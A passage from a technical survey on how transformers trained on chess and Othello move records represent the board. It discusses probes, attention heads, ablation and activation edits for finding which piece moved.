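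The test supports the weaker conclusion that different routes to a position lead to similar vectors. Positions that occur ten times in such a sample are probably mostly openings, and the sequences that reach them tend to have the same length and contain the same moves, while random pairs of sequences have much less in common. A stricter test would compare sequences of equal length whose final positions differ by only one piece.

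Similarity also kept rising after layer 8, although the board became no easier to read. The later rise may come from the next-move prediction, which should also be similar when the position is the same.

The result doesn't answer the main question about the moving piece. A network that updates the board step by step could produce the same vector for a position as one that reconstructs the board from the earlier moves. This network also receives every origin square in its input.

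### Present, readable or computed here

Suppose that Chess-GPT reads "Nd2" and that a linear probe at the following space first shows b1 empty after layer 5. An earlier layer may already have identified the knight from b1 as the piece that moved, but in a form that a linear probe couldn't read. Layer 5 might then only convert the result into a linear form. In OthelloGPT, a linear probe for black and white discs failed on the same activations where a non-linear one succeeded.

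The network may also have computed the result at another character. For example, it could identify the knight at the "2" in layer 4, and an attention head in layer 5 could then copy the result to the space. A probe at the space would find the change in layer 5, even though the network computed the result one layer lower and one character earlier.

A further calculation can show which components make the square readable. Since the residual stream is a sum, any linear reading of it splits into contributions from the parts of the network. After "Nd2" it is Black's turn, so the knight belongs to the opponent. Let *d* be the probe's column for "empty" on b1 minus its column for "opponent's knight" on b1. Then

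$$d \cdot x = d \cdot x_0 + \sum_{l}\Big(\sum_{h} d \cdot \mathrm{head}_{l,h} + d \cdot \mathrm{MLP}_l\Big)$$

where $x_0$ is the vector before the first layer and the sums run over all layers and heads up to the probe. A large positive term means that the component pushes the reading towards "empty". Nanda and colleagues used this kind of calculation to find which heads in OthelloGPT's first layer mark a square as occupied. But a head with a large term may still only be copying a result from elsewhere, so the calculation shows where the board direction gets written and not necessarily where the network chose the piece.

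The board that a probe reads may also differ from the one the network relies on. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* examines one model trained on the move records of 16 million Lichess games. The model played against an opponent that chose moves to confuse the probe. When this opponent led the model to make an illegal move, the probe's board allowed that move only 19% of the time and ruled it out in the other cases.

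The study therefore argues that the probed board has little causal role in most of its models. But it probed only the last layer, and in the network of Davis and colleagues, the board was most readable several layers earlier. By the last layer, a network may already have used the board to choose its move. Testing whether a network uses the board requires intervening at earlier layers, for example by editing activations along the board directions.

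### A probe for the origin square

Board probes show the result of a move, but a researcher could also train a probe to give a high probability to the square the latest move came from. The probe would use one matrix with 512 rows and 64 columns, one column for each square. A researcher could train such a probe after every layer, at the last digit of the move and at each of the next few characters. Castling would need separate treatment because two pieces leave their squares.

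White's and Black's moves should probably have separate probes here too. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* describes a sparse autoencoder feature that was active for a knight on e2 in one game and on e7 in others. Both squares are one step in front of a back rank, on opposite sides of the board, so the network may represent some squares from one player's point of view. The paper calls this interpretation subjective, and it rests on a few examples.

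The closest published experiment is in Othello. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to detect which discs the latest move had flipped, since these make up most of the difference between the old board and the new one. The probes' F1 score rose from 0.75 at the first depth measured to 0.97 at the sixth. When the researchers subtracted the "flipped" direction from the activations, the network's predictions mostly matched the changed board, so the direction also affects the output.

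This doesn't show that the model builds the whole board by updating it one move at a time. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer can't track a full game that way, because each update would have to happen in a higher layer than the one before. A full Othello game would need 60 layers. Chess-GPT has the same limit, with only 8 or 16 layers for an input of up to about 184 individual moves. It must get most of the board in some other way, although it could still compute what the latest move changed.

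Apparently no one has published an origin-square probe trained on a network that reads SAN. Such a probe would reveal little on a UCI network, because it could detect the token that names the square. The chess probe described earlier, for moves that need an extra letter, concerns future moves.

Even in Chess-GPT, a high probe score would need to be compared with two controls. The first is a table of the most common origin for each written move, which would already give g1 for most early cases of "Nf3". The second is the same kind of classifier trained directly on the old board and the written move. It is needed because a linear probe could add evidence that a knight stood on b1 to evidence that the destination is d2, and so pick b1 even if the network had never made that choice. Only a score clearly above both controls would suggest that the network had identified the origin itself.

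If the origin-square probe found b1 in layer 3 and, at the same character, the board probe showed b1 empty only from layer 5, the network might be identifying the piece first and updating the board afterwards. If the board probe showed b1 empty while the origin-square probe still scored close to its controls, reading back would be more likely, though the network could also be storing the origin in a form that a linear probe can't read.

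## What attention heads could fetch from earlier moves

When Chess-GPT reads "Nd2", the move doesn't show whether the knight came from b1 or f3. That depends on earlier moves, and only attention heads can bring information from those moves to the current character. What a head can select and copy therefore limits how the network can find the moving piece.

### How a head selects and copies

A head uses four learned matrices. At the current position *t*, the matrix $W_Q$ turns the residual stream into a query, a vector that determines which earlier positions will match. $W_K$ turns the vector at every position *s* up to *t* into a key. The head multiplies the query with each key and converts the results into weights that add up to one:

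$$a_{t,s} = \mathrm{softmax}_{s\le t}\left(\frac{(W_Q x_t)\cdot(W_K x_s)}{\sqrt{64}}\right)$$

The 64 is the length of each query and key, since in the standard design Chess-GPT's 8 heads share the 512 numbers equally. The other two matrices control what the head copies. $W_V$ extracts a value from each position, and $W_O$ writes the weighted mixture of these values into the residual stream at *t*:

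$$\mathrm{head}(x_1,\dots,x_t) = W_O\sum_{s\le t} a_{t,s}\,W_V x_s$$

In the game 1.d4 d5 2.Nf3 Nf6 3.Nc3 Bf5 4.Nd2, the knight that moves to d2 comes from f3. Suppose the early layers have combined the characters of each move, so that the vector at the "2" of "Nd2" represents a white knight arriving on d2, and the vector at the "3" of "Nf3" represents one arriving on f3. A head in the next layer could have queries and keys that match when two moves belong to the same player, involve the same kind of piece, and end on squares a knight's move apart. "Nd2" would match "Nf3" but not "Nc3", because a knight can't go from c3 to d2, or "Nf6", because that move is Black's. The head would copy "f3" to the "2" of "Nd2", where an MLP could mark f3 as empty.

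A single head could plausibly do this much. A table with 64 rows and 64 columns can record which squares are a knight's move apart, and queries and keys of 64 numbers are long enough to encode any such table. Matching the player and the kind of piece uses some of those numbers too, but several heads could share the work.

Blocked lines are harder to detect because the score for a position depends only on the vector there and the vector at *t*. A head that matches a rook's destination with the square the rook last reached can't also check for a bishop between the two squares unless an earlier layer has put that information into one of the vectors. The same applies to pins.

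A head also has to put its weight somewhere when no earlier move matches, as when a knight leaves its starting square for the first time. The semicolon at the start of the text is a natural place. The vector there is identical in every game because of causal masking, so a head that attends to it can only add a constant. The initial position is also identical in every game, so this constant could stand for "still on its starting square".

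This is only a sketch of what the architecture allows. No published result shows that Chess-GPT has such a head.

### Where the last mention misleads

The simplest rule for finding a piece in a game record is that it stands where the text last mentioned it. The rule often works. A king's origin square is the destination of its last move, unless it has castled or not yet moved. For either of a player's two original bishops, it is the last square of the same colour that the player moved a bishop to. In other cases, the rule gives the wrong answer or none.

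| Problem | Moves | Last mention | Actual place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two knights | 1.d4 d5 2.Nf3 Nf6 3.Nc3 Bf5 4.Nd2 | White knight on c3 | The knight that goes to d2 was on f3 |
| Piece that never moved | 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Nc3 | White knight on f3 | The knight that goes to c3 was on b1 |
| Capture | 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Nxe5 Nxe5 | White knight on e5 | Off the board |
| Castling | 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5 a6 4.Ba4 Nf6 5.O-O Be7 6.Re1 | No rook mentioned | The rook that goes to e1 was on f1 |
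| En passant | 1.e4 Nf6 2.e5 d5 3.exd6 | Black pawn on d5 | Off the board |

The head described above would handle the two-knight game, because it is limited to squares from which a knight can reach d2. It would fail if White played 3.Ne5 instead of 3.Nc3, even with the rest of the text unchanged, including 4.Nd2. The head would still match "Nf3", because f3 is a knight's move from d2, but that knight has moved to e5, and the one that goes to d2 comes from b1. Preferring recent moves doesn't help, because "Nf3" is the most recent match in both games.

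To get this right, the network has to infer that "Ne5" emptied f3, which the text doesn't state. SAN gives the destination of every move except castling, but rarely the origin. A square holds the last piece that arrived there unless that piece has since left, and to find out whether it has, the network must work out where later moves started.

UCI records both the origin and destination squares. In "g1f3 f3e5", the last mention of f3 is as an origin square, so f3 is empty. Apart from castling and en passant, a UCI network can find out whether a square is occupied with one search for its latest mention. Identifying the piece can take more steps, because the network may have to trace the piece on e5 back to f3 and then to g1. Sometimes the shape of the last move is enough, since only a knight can go from f3 to e5.

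### Why the network cannot update one move at a time

A simple chess program avoids all these problems by keeping a current board and applying each move to it, so by the time it reads "Nd2", f3 is already empty. A transformer can't do this for a whole game, as Nanda and colleagues pointed out for Othello.

Suppose that the complete board after move *n*, counting White's and Black's moves separately, first exists in layer $\ell_n$. To compute it from the previous board, a head has to fetch that board from an earlier position, and heads can use only what lower layers have produced there. An MLP in the same layer can then apply the new move. Each update therefore ends at least one layer above the last:

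$$\ell_n \ge \ell_{n-1} + 1, \qquad \text{and since } \ell_1 \ge 1, \qquad \ell_n \ge n$$

With 8 layers, the network could complete at most 8 updates, enough for four moves by each player. A game of 40 turns has 80 moves and would need 80 layers. The extra characters in the text don't help, because each transfer of information to a later character uses a layer.

The limit would be lower in practice, because the network also has to join the characters of each move and choose its next move. In Karvonen's 8-layer network, linear probes recover the board most accurately after layer 6. If joining the characters takes two layers, about four of those six remain for everything else.

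One way around the limit is to read results directly from the text. PGN includes some information that the network would otherwise have to compute from the board, such as the "+" for a check or the "b" in "Nbd2". The network reads these marks at the bottom layer, however late in the game they appear. But they give only fragments of the position, and most moves have no such marks.

The argument rules out only a method that builds each board from the previous one, applying one move per layer. A layer might instead apply several moves at once. Covering 80 moves in 8 layers would take ten moves per layer.

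The network could also combine moves in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on. Seven rounds can cover up to 128 moves, so 80 moves would take seven rounds instead of 80 steps. This is easier in UCI, where "g1f3" and "f3e5" combine into "whatever was on g1 is now on e5", regardless of the rest of the board. In SAN, the effect of "Nd2" depends on where the knights are, so a summary of several moves would have to represent several possibilities until it was combined with the earlier part of the game.

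### Reading back takes fewer steps

Reading back avoids the long chain by computing each square from the moves that affect it. In the game with 3.Ne5, the network needs only two sequential steps. It matches "Ne5" with the knight on f3, then rules out f3 when it reads "Nd2". Step-by-step updating would apply all seven moves, although most of them don't involve White's knights.

The match between "Ne5" and f3 also doesn't depend on where the f3 knight came from. That knight is the only White knight that could reach e5, whether or not the network has worked out that g1 is empty. Whenever the text and the geometry settle a move, the network doesn't need earlier origins, and the chain starts again. An extra letter in the notation often has the same effect. Long chains arise only in a series of knight or rook moves where each is ambiguous until the network has worked out the origin of the previous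 one.

If Chess-GPT reads back like this, it should make more errors as these chains get longer, while the number of moves played should matter much less. One could test this by keeping game length fixed and sorting positions by how many earlier origins a reader must work out in sequence to identify the moving piece. If probe accuracy falls sharply beyond a certain number, that would also suggest how many layers the network has for this task.

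A network can gather the necessary moves without searching for a particular one. Suppose a head gives equal weight to all of White's moves, and that each contributes +1 to the square where a piece arrived and −1 to the square it left. As long as nothing is captured, the total gives White's occupied squares:

$$\mathrm{occupied}_n(s) = \mathrm{occupied}_0(s) + \mathrm{arrivals}_n(s) - \mathrm{departures}_n(s)$$

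Because attention weights add up to one, the head would produce an average instead of a total, and each move would count for less as the game went on. Captures are also a problem, because a black piece landing on e5 removes a white piece only if one is there, and a fixed contribution from that move can't depend on this. In SAN, the network would have to work out which squares the pieces left before it could add up the departures. Even so, this kind of counting could produce a rough board in very few layers, and later layers could correct it.

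The most direct published attempt to find the actual method is an algorithm Mei proposed in a poster at a 2025 workshop on small-scale research at the International Conference on Machine Learning. It is for a transformer trained on chess games in PGN and built in the style of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. An algorithm for such a network should predict, for example, that "Nd2" empties f3 after 3.Nc3 but b1 after 3.Ne5, and identify the heads that produce the difference.

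### How much access to the whole game helps

A network that retrieves information from early moves should do worse when it loses direct access to them. Toshniwal and colleagues limited attention in their UCI networks to the 50 most recent tokens, or about 25 moves, then tested again whether the networks gave a legal destination for the next piece to move. The test positions came after at least 51 moves, so roughly half or more of the moves played were out of direct reach.

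| Network | Legal, 15,000 training games | Legal, 50,000 training games |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, whole game | 74.0% | 92.9% |
| Transformer, last 50 tokens | 69.5% | 86.0% |
| Reformer | 71.0% | 86.4% |
| Performer | 65.4% | 89.2% |
| LSTM | 60.2% | 73.8% |

Reformer and Performer are transformer variants that approximate full attention to save computation. An LSTM is a recurrent network, so it can't go back to earlier moves. With 200,000 training games, the LSTM reached 93.4%, compared with 97.7% for the ordinary transformer. The study's results for the 50-token window at that training set size are doubtful because they match Performer's to the decimal on all five measures, which looks like a copying error.

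Toshniwal and colleagues conclude that a model needs access to the entire move history to perform well. In principle, a player needs only the current position, the castling rights and any possible en passant capture to find the legal moves. But their networks did better when they could attend to the moves that led to the position.

This fits the idea that the transformer reads back to earlier moves, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears. If the 50-token limit applied separately in each layer, information from early moves could still reach the end of the game in several hops. A game of 100 moves has 200 tokens, which would take four or five hops, and the network has 12 layers. So the restricted network may have lost accuracy because passing information along used up layers. The LSTM is also hard to compare with the transformer, since it had 24 to 32 million parameters and the transformer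 had 85 million.

In 1,000 positions, the full-attention network chose a destination outside the piece's pattern of movement 168 times when trained on 15,000 games, 16 times with 50,000 and once with 200,000. The number of moves through another piece fell more slowly, from 48 to 30 and then 10, and the number that left the king in check fell from 40 to 25 and then 12.

Such a difference makes sense if heads fetch information about one piece at a time. A piece's own moves can reveal what kind of piece it is, but determining whether its path is clear requires the contents of several squares, each with its own history. With 50,000 games, Performer made 41 errors in which the move was impossible for that kind of piece, compared with 16 for full attention. Toshniwal and colleagues suggest that Performer's partial attention may miss the earlier positions in the move sequence that identify the piece.

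### Attention patterns in a UCI network

Davis and Sukthankar, in *Decoding Chess Mastery*, studied where the heads of one of these UCI networks attend. The network has 12 layers with 12 heads each. They ran it on the first 20 tokens, or ten moves, of 1,000 Lichess games and averaged each head's attention weights over all the games. They sorted the averages by visual pattern and named four common types.

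| Pattern | Heads | Where the head attends |
|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 3 | Earlier origin squares when the network chooses an origin, earlier destinations when it chooses a destination |
| Big checkers | 20 | All the earlier moves of one player |
| Columns | 7 | Only origin squares, or only destination squares, throughout the game |
| Window pane | 7 | For example, White's earlier destinations when White needs a destination, and otherwise all positions about equally |

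A few heads follow rarer patterns. Two heads in layer 1 attend four tokens back, to the same player's previous origin or destination. When the network is choosing a destination, one head in layer 3 attends only to the origin square just given. When the network is choosing an origin, the same head attends to both players' earlier destinations.

A network that finds pieces by reading back through earlier moves would need to separate White's moves from Black's and arrivals from departures, and these patterns do both. None of them picks out the earlier moves of one particular knight, but a head that did so would be hard to find by averaging over 1,000 games. A pattern shows up in the average only if the head attends to roughly the same places whatever moves the players make. A head that followed one knight would attend to move 2 in one game and move 7 in another, so its average attention would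 be spread across many moves.

The four common patterns account for 37 of the 144 heads, so any piece-finding heads may well be among the rest. Davis and Sukthankar describe three heads in the last layer as diffuse and probably very dependent on the state of the game. The first ten moves are poor for finding piece-finding heads, because few pieces have moved more than once by then.

Of the 37 heads, 32 are in the first seven layers. Davis and Sukthankar compared the heads' depth with the depth at which the network's next-move prediction settles, by converting the residual stream after each layer into predictions. After layer 9, these predictions were already close to the final ones, with a median cosine similarity of 92%. In one example, where the network had to move the bishop on c1, it favoured the final choice, e3, from layer 2 onwards.

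In *Decoding Chess Mastery*, Davis and Sukthankar infer a significant interaction between the structured heads and the choice of move. But both could occur in the first two thirds of the network without one causing the other. In the 12-layer UCI network of Davis and colleagues, the board was most readable at layers 7 to 8, so the structured heads might equally be gathering moves to represent the board. Davis and Sukthankar can't tell which explanation is right, because they deliberately did not study how the network represents the board and did not disable any heads to see what would change.

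The patterns would look different in Chess-GPT. In UCI, every turn before a promotion takes four tokens, so a head can find a player's previous move by looking back a fixed number of tokens. Chess-GPT reads PGN, where "e4" has two characters and "Nbxd7+" has six, so its heads have to recognise moves by their content or by nearby characters, such as the period before White's move.

### Heads that follow one player in Othello

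Heads that select one player's moves also appear in transformers trained on Othello. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, examined the attention of an 8-layer network on a sample game. Many heads attended mainly to moves by the player about to move ("mine") or to moves by the opponent ("theirs"). Nearly all heads in layers 3 and 4 were one of these two types. According to the paper's text, this is also true of layers 1 and 2, but in its own count, 37.5% of heads in layer 1 and 25% in layer 2 fall under "other".

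In early layers, these heads attended to moves from the whole game, and in later layers mostly to the nearest ones. Heads that attended mainly to the first move appeared almost only in the last two layers. Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the network has largely finished computing the board by layer 5.

In the Othello probe results, 90.8% of squares were already readable as "mine", "yours" or "empty" after the first layer. Heads in that layer have only the written moves and their places in the text to work with, so the layer must get this rough board directly from the moves, with no earlier boards to copy. Accuracy rose to 98.3% after layer 4 and 99.5% after layer 6, when the heads could also use the results of lower layers. Empty squares make the first figure easier to reach, since an Othello square is empty until someone plays there and occupied from then on.

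Chess-GPT is slower to represent the board. Linear probes recover very little of it from the output of layer 1, perhaps because the network must first join characters into moves. Othello is also simpler because its discs never move, so a head never has to identify which square a disc came from.

### What a head contributes

Attention weights show which positions a head reads from, but not what information it copies. By the middle layers, the vector at the "3" of "Nf3" can contain information about the whole game up to that point. A head that attends there might copy the knight's square, the position of Black's bishop, or nothing that affects the board. In Othello, for example, heads that attend to the first move can't get any information about later moves from it, however large their weights, because the vector at that position was computed before those moves appeared.

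An output test measures what the head adds, using the same calculation that splits a probe's reading into contributions from each component. If *d* is now "f3 is empty" minus "opponent's knight on f3", the head's contribution splits further, into one term for each character up to *t*:

$$d\cdot\mathrm{head}(x_1,\dots,x_t) = \sum_{s\le t} a_{t,s}\,\big(d\cdot W_O W_V x_s\big)$$

The attention pattern gives only the first factor, $a_{t,s}$. If the second factor is close to zero, even an attention weight of 0.9 contributes almost nothing to the reading of f3.

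*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, a write-up of a bachelor's thesis, applies this kind of test to the heads that follow one player. Their attention patterns were almost the same in every game and usually gave less weight to distant moves. The author suspected that these heads copy the colour of each disc from earlier positions and give extra weight to positions where the disc had just been flipped. In one example, the network's representation had the wrong colour for the disc on D3 at move 18, and the second layer's attention corrected it at move 19. Splitting the attention output by position supported the idea that the correction came from move 16, where the disc had been flipped.

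The author then tested the idea on 64,000 games by keeping only the parts of the residual stream that represent "mine", "yours" and "flipped", plus the average activation, and passing these through the attention layers. A probe on the result gave the same disc colours as a probe on the real attention output 81.8% of the time. With only two colours, guessing would agree about half the time. Agreement reached 97% for some layers, moves and squares. The author calls the account a rough approximation, which seems right, since almost one disc in five still came out differently.

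If this account is broadly correct, OthelloGPT combines step-by-step updating with reading from earlier moves. Each layer builds a better board from the layer below's rough boards for about the last ten moves. According to the same write-up, the board in every layer is very accurate up to some point in the game and then gets worse. Since games last up to 60 moves and the network has 8 layers, that point has to advance by several moves per layer, which is more than one update per layer can achieve.

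Chess-GPT could work similarly. An early layer might leave knights on both g1 and f3 after "Nf3", and a later layer might remove the one on g1. Plotting probe accuracy by layer and move number for Chess-GPT would show whether its boards also become reliable further into the game with each layer.

An output test can show that a head writes towards "f3 is empty", but later layers may not use this contribution, or may reverse it. Ablation tests whether the network depends on the head by replacing the head's output with zeros, or with its average over many games, and measuring what changes. The average is usually better, because zeros can put the network into a state that never occurs in normal play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) used ablation to identify the heads responsible for looking several moves ahead in a chess model that takes the board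 as input.

Ablation can also reveal dependencies that attention patterns don't suggest. The Othello thesis removed everything that layers 2 to 7 passed directly to the last MLP, keeping only the first layer's result and the output of the last layer's attention. The network's top choice was still illegal only 0.061% of the time, up from 0.007%. So nearly everything the last MLP needed from those six layers reached it through the last layer's heads. But the network's F1 score for listing all the legal moves fell from 0.993 to 0.961.

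For Chess-GPT, the two versions of 4.Nd2 would make a good first test. A head that finds the moving piece should contribute towards "f3 is empty" after 3.Nc3 and towards "b1 is empty" after 3.Ne5. Removing it should make the probe fail to show that the knight left its old square, while still showing a knight on d2. If the probe still shows the old square as empty, another head may supply the same information, so the researcher would also have to remove heads in groups. If the whole board becomes unreadable, the head probably does something more general, such as separating White's moves from Black's.

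## Editing the board along probe directions

Removing a head tests whether the network depends on it, but one head may have several functions. Researchers can make a narrower change by leaving every component in place and editing what the residual stream represents about one square. If they erase the pawn on c2 from that representation and the network then plays as though the pawn were gone, its later layers must be using the part that was edited.

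### How the edit works

Karvonen edits Chess-GPT by adding a multiple of one vector to the residual stream:

$$x' = x + \alpha p$$

Here *x* is the vector of 512 numbers after some layer, and *p* is a board direction, such as the probe's column for "my pawn on c2", rescaled to length 1. The number α sets the size of the change. A negative α pushes *x* away from "my pawn on c2", which erases the pawn, and a positive α adds one. The text of the game stays the same.

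Karvonen chose the step size α and the layers to edit by trial and error, without an exhaustive search. He got the best results by editing layers 4 to 7 of the 8-layer network with a step of 1.5, and every second layer from 5 to 13 of the 16-layer network with a step of 2. Editing more layers generally required a smaller step. According to his blog post *Manipulating Chess-GPT’s World Model*, the network keeps moving the erased piece if the step is too small, and produces random characters if it is too large.

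He also tried calculating α separately for each position so that the probe's score for the erased piece always fell to −10, but this did one or two percentage points worse than a fixed step. Adding the "empty" direction while subtracting the pawn direction also made the results worse. Both changes should have made the probe more certain that the square was empty, so the probe's columns probably only approximate what the later layers read.

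### Erasing a piece the network was about to move

In each of 5,000 positions, Karvonen found the network's most likely move and the piece that would make it. If this was the pawn on c2, for example, he subtracted the probe direction for "my pawn on c2" from the residual stream and removed the pawn from a copy of the real board. He then sampled five moves from the edited network and counted how many were legal without the pawn. Erasing a random piece would have made the test too easy, because most of the network's likely moves would have stayed legal even if the edit did nothing.

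| Network | Edit | Legal on the real board | Legal on the altered board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | None | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 16 layers | Piece erased | 85.4% | 92.0% |
| 8 layers | None | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 8 layers | Piece erased | 81.8% | 90.4% |

Without the edit, the network usually failed on the altered board by trying to move the missing piece. When Karvonen searched for the best step size in each position, the share of legal moves reached about 98%. That figure is an upper bound, since the search required knowing which moves were legal.

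The edited networks probably treat c2 as empty, rather than just avoiding moves with the c2 pawn. Some of their moves are legal only with the piece gone, such as a queen on d3 moving to c2. The edited 16-layer network's moves were illegal 14.6% of the time on the real board but only 8.0% of the time on the altered one, so at least 6.6% of its moves were of this kind. For the 8-layer network, the figure is at least 8.6%. Unedited networks make an illegal move of any kind at most 0.2% of the time.

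The edit also had side effects. In Karvonen's example, the probe no longer showed a pawn on c2, but it showed White's other pawns less distinctly too. The formula explains how this can happen. For any other board direction *q*, the edit changes the probe's reading as follows:

$$q\cdot x' = q\cdot x + \alpha\,(q\cdot p)$$

The reading stays the same only if *q* and *p* are perpendicular. The probe has 832 columns, one for each pairing of 64 squares with 13 possible contents, but a 512-dimensional space can hold at most 512 mutually perpendicular vectors, so some columns must overlap. The blurred pawns suggest that this overlap affects the same kind of piece on different squares.

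Counting legal moves can miss this damage, because five sampled moves involve few of the pieces on the board. The overlap would cause particular trouble in an experiment designed to show which of two knights the network picks as the moving piece, because an edit meant for the knight on f3 might also weaken the network's representation of the knight on b1.

### How strong an edit should be

Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, varied the strength of such edits in a 12-layer network trained on UCI games. They scaled each edit to the residual stream it was changing:

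$$x' = x + \eta\,\lVert \mathrm{LayerNorm}(x)\rVert\,\frac{u}{\lVert u\rVert}$$

The vector *u* is a probe column, with a minus sign if the edit removes a piece. LayerNorm is the rescaling that each layer applies to its input, and η is the strength of the edit. Davis and Sukthankar measured success by legal move probability mass, the total probability that the network gives to next tokens that fit a legal move:

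$$P(y \mid B) = \sum_{v\in G_B} y_v$$

Here *B* is the board used for scoring, $G_B$ is the set of tokens that can continue a legal move on that board, and $y_v$ is the probability of token *v*. If the edit erases a bishop from c1, *B* is the board without that bishop.

Davis and Sukthankar tried strengths from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.05 on the first 25 turns of 500 games. With a suitable strength, such as 0.3, the edited network gave 92% of its probability to legal tokens. The exception was the first move, which needed a stronger edit. The range of strengths that worked was narrow, and its centre at move *x* was roughly

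$$H(x) = 0.3 + 0.7e^{-x}$$

Davis and Sukthankar suggest that the best strength falls because each new token changes the residual stream less than the one before. They also think the workable range narrows because later activations contain finer information, which a strong edit can overwrite. They did not test either explanation. An edit that fails late in a game may have had the wrong strength, so an experimenter should try several strengths before concluding that the network doesn't use a direction.

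### Linear probes and sparse autoencoders

In a larger study of such a network, Davis and colleagues made 498,058 edits at a fixed strength of 0.5 and compared several kinds of vector. The last column of the table shows how much probability the network assigned to tokens that are legal on the board the edit was meant to produce.

| Edit | Number of edits | Legal probability on the intended board |
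|---|---|---|
| None | – | 41.0% |
| Linear probe direction | 498,058 | 88.8% |
| Sparse autoencoder directions | 403,848 | About 41% |

Davis and colleagues built the sparse autoencoder directions in two ways. In the first, they trained a probe on the autoencoder's features and translated its weights back into the residual stream. In the second, they took the difference between the average features with and without the piece. They report a 41% success rate for these edits, but the network scores 41.0% with no edit, so the edits did almost nothing. Yet probes on the same kind of features had classified up to 88% of squares correctly, which shows that a probe's accuracy can be a poor guide to whether its directions work as edits. The comparison might still be somewhat unfair to sparse autoencoders, since the study reports only one edit strength and these directions may need a different one.

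The linear probe edit left the network's first choice unchanged only 0.05% of the time, compared with 98.75% for a random vector of the same length. The edit's effect therefore depends on its direction, not just its size.

Davis and colleagues also tried adding the network's state from six tokens later in the game. This gave 62.0% legal probability on the later board and 55.0% on the original one. They conclude that the later state contains too much information. But they added the later state to the current one instead of replacing the current one, so the result mixed two positions. Six tokens also cover three single moves, so a different player is usually to move in the later position.

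Legal probability mass is an easier test than Karvonen's. When the next token is an origin square, the network can score well by shifting its probability from the erased piece to any other movable piece. In Karvonen's test, the whole sampled move had to be legal. The 88.8% is therefore weaker evidence that the network treats the erased piece's square as empty.

The edits worked for most squares and pieces. They failed most clearly for black queens on White's back rank, especially on a1. Davis and colleagues suspect that this is because black pawns promote on that rank, and promotions are rare in the training data. The edits came from roughly the first nine turns, and those on Black's pieces most often removed a piece from its starting square. The results therefore provide little evidence about pieces that have moved several times.

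### The best depth for editing

In the preprint of the larger study, but not in the journal article, Davis and colleagues also compare edits at different layers. They report that edits before the first layer or just after it had very little effect. Edits began to work after layer 2, had a substantial effect from layer 3, and became less successful after layer 7. Editing worked best between layers 3 and 7, while the linear probe classified squares most accurately at layers 7 and 8.

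Chess-GPT shows a similar gap. When Karvonen edited only one layer of the 8-layer network, the share of legal moves on the altered board depended heavily on the layer:

| Layer edited | Legal moves | Percentage points above or below no edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | −33.3 |
| 2 | 23.0% | −18.0 |
| 3 | 47.6% | +6.6 |
| 4 | 73.4% | +32.4 |
| 5 | 85.5% | +44.5 |
| 6 | 77.2% | +36.2 |
| 7 | 56.8% | +15.8 |
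| 8 | 42.5% | +1.5 |

Karvonen calls the best of these layer 4 in his caption, so the numbering may be off by one. Either way, it comes before layer 6, where his probe was most accurate.

Davis and colleagues explain that early edits fail because the network has not yet encoded the information, and late edits fail because the network has already used it. They conclude that edits work best at the layer where the network first establishes the information. If so, editing could help locate the board computation, and a search for the components that write the board should start several layers below the one where probes are most accurate.

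In Karvonen's experiments, an edit after the last layer gave 42.5% legal moves, almost the same as the 41.0% with no edit. This fits well with the explanation that an edit this late has little effect because no attention head or MLP remains to use the altered board.

The choice of layer may also explain a negative result in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*. In all twelve of its networks trained on random games, an opponent that tried to confuse the board probe caused illegal moves less often than one that moved at random. With ordinary training on ten million games, for example, it caused an illegal move in 54.1% of games, compared with 67.3% for the random opponent. If the networks relied on the board that the probe reads, confusing the probe should have caused more illegal moves. But the probe read the last layer, where Karvonen's edits had no effect either.

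The explanation for early edits is less certain. The residual stream is a sum, so subtracting a pawn before the network adds it could give the same total as subtracting it afterwards. Early edits may fail because the probes at those depths are poor. If a probe mostly reflects where pieces usually stand, later layers are unlikely to use its direction. In Chess-GPT, edits after layers 1 and 2 did worse than no edit, so they evidently disrupted the network's play. An experimenter could test whether poor probe directions cause the failures by applying the direction from layer 5 at layers 1 to 4. If those edits worked, the poor directions would explain why the original ones failed.

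The best layer to edit may also depend on the stage of the game. Hazineh and colleagues found that OthelloGPT used linear board information only in certain layers and at certain game lengths. For studying the moving piece, sorting the edits by how recently the erased piece had moved would be more useful than sorting them by game length. If edits on recently moved pieces worked best one or two layers later than edits on pieces that had never moved, the network would probably be adding the latest move to a board representation that was already mostly complete.

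### What a successful edit leaves open

When an edit works, some component after the edited layer must read the altered direction, but the edit doesn't show which earlier component wrote it. Suppose a researcher erases the knight on f3 after layer 5, and Chess-GPT stops moving it. The result would be the same whether a head in layer 3 had copied the knight's square from "Nf3" or an MLP had updated a board that already contained the knight.

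A successful edit may change the output through a pathway the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that an edit along a chosen direction can activate such a dormant pathway. Suppose *p* combines two components. The first varies with the knight's square, but no later layer uses it. Later layers do use the second, but it normally stays constant. An edit along *p* would change the output through the second component, even though the network uses neither component to track the knight.

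This is a greater risk for directions that researchers optimise to change the output. Karvonen's probes learned only to classify squares, so nothing in their training favoured the dormant part. It is also hard to explain the moves onto newly emptied squares by an unrelated pathway. The edits are therefore good evidence that Chess-GPT uses its board, but finding the components that write it requires other tests.

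### Finding the components that write the move

A researcher can split any probe reading into contributions from the individual heads and MLPs. After "Nd2", they could project each component's output onto the direction for a knight arriving on d2 and onto the directions for the squares the knight might have left.

The arrival direction says little about the origin, because the text names d2. The squares a knight's move from d2 are b1, b3, c4, e4, f1 and f3. For each of these squares *k*, let $d_k$ be the probe's column for "empty" minus its column for the knight that moved. If *c* is the output of one component and *o* is the true origin, a simple measure of how well the component singles out the origin is

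$$S_c = d_o\cdot c - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k\ne o} d_k\cdot c$$

The researcher would average $S_c$ over many games in which the written move is the same but the knight comes from different squares. Components with a high average would be candidates for identifying the piece that moved, though they might instead copy the result from another component. Because board directions overlap, a component that strongly writes "knight on d2" might also seem to empty f3. Removing the best candidates would show whether the board update depends on them.

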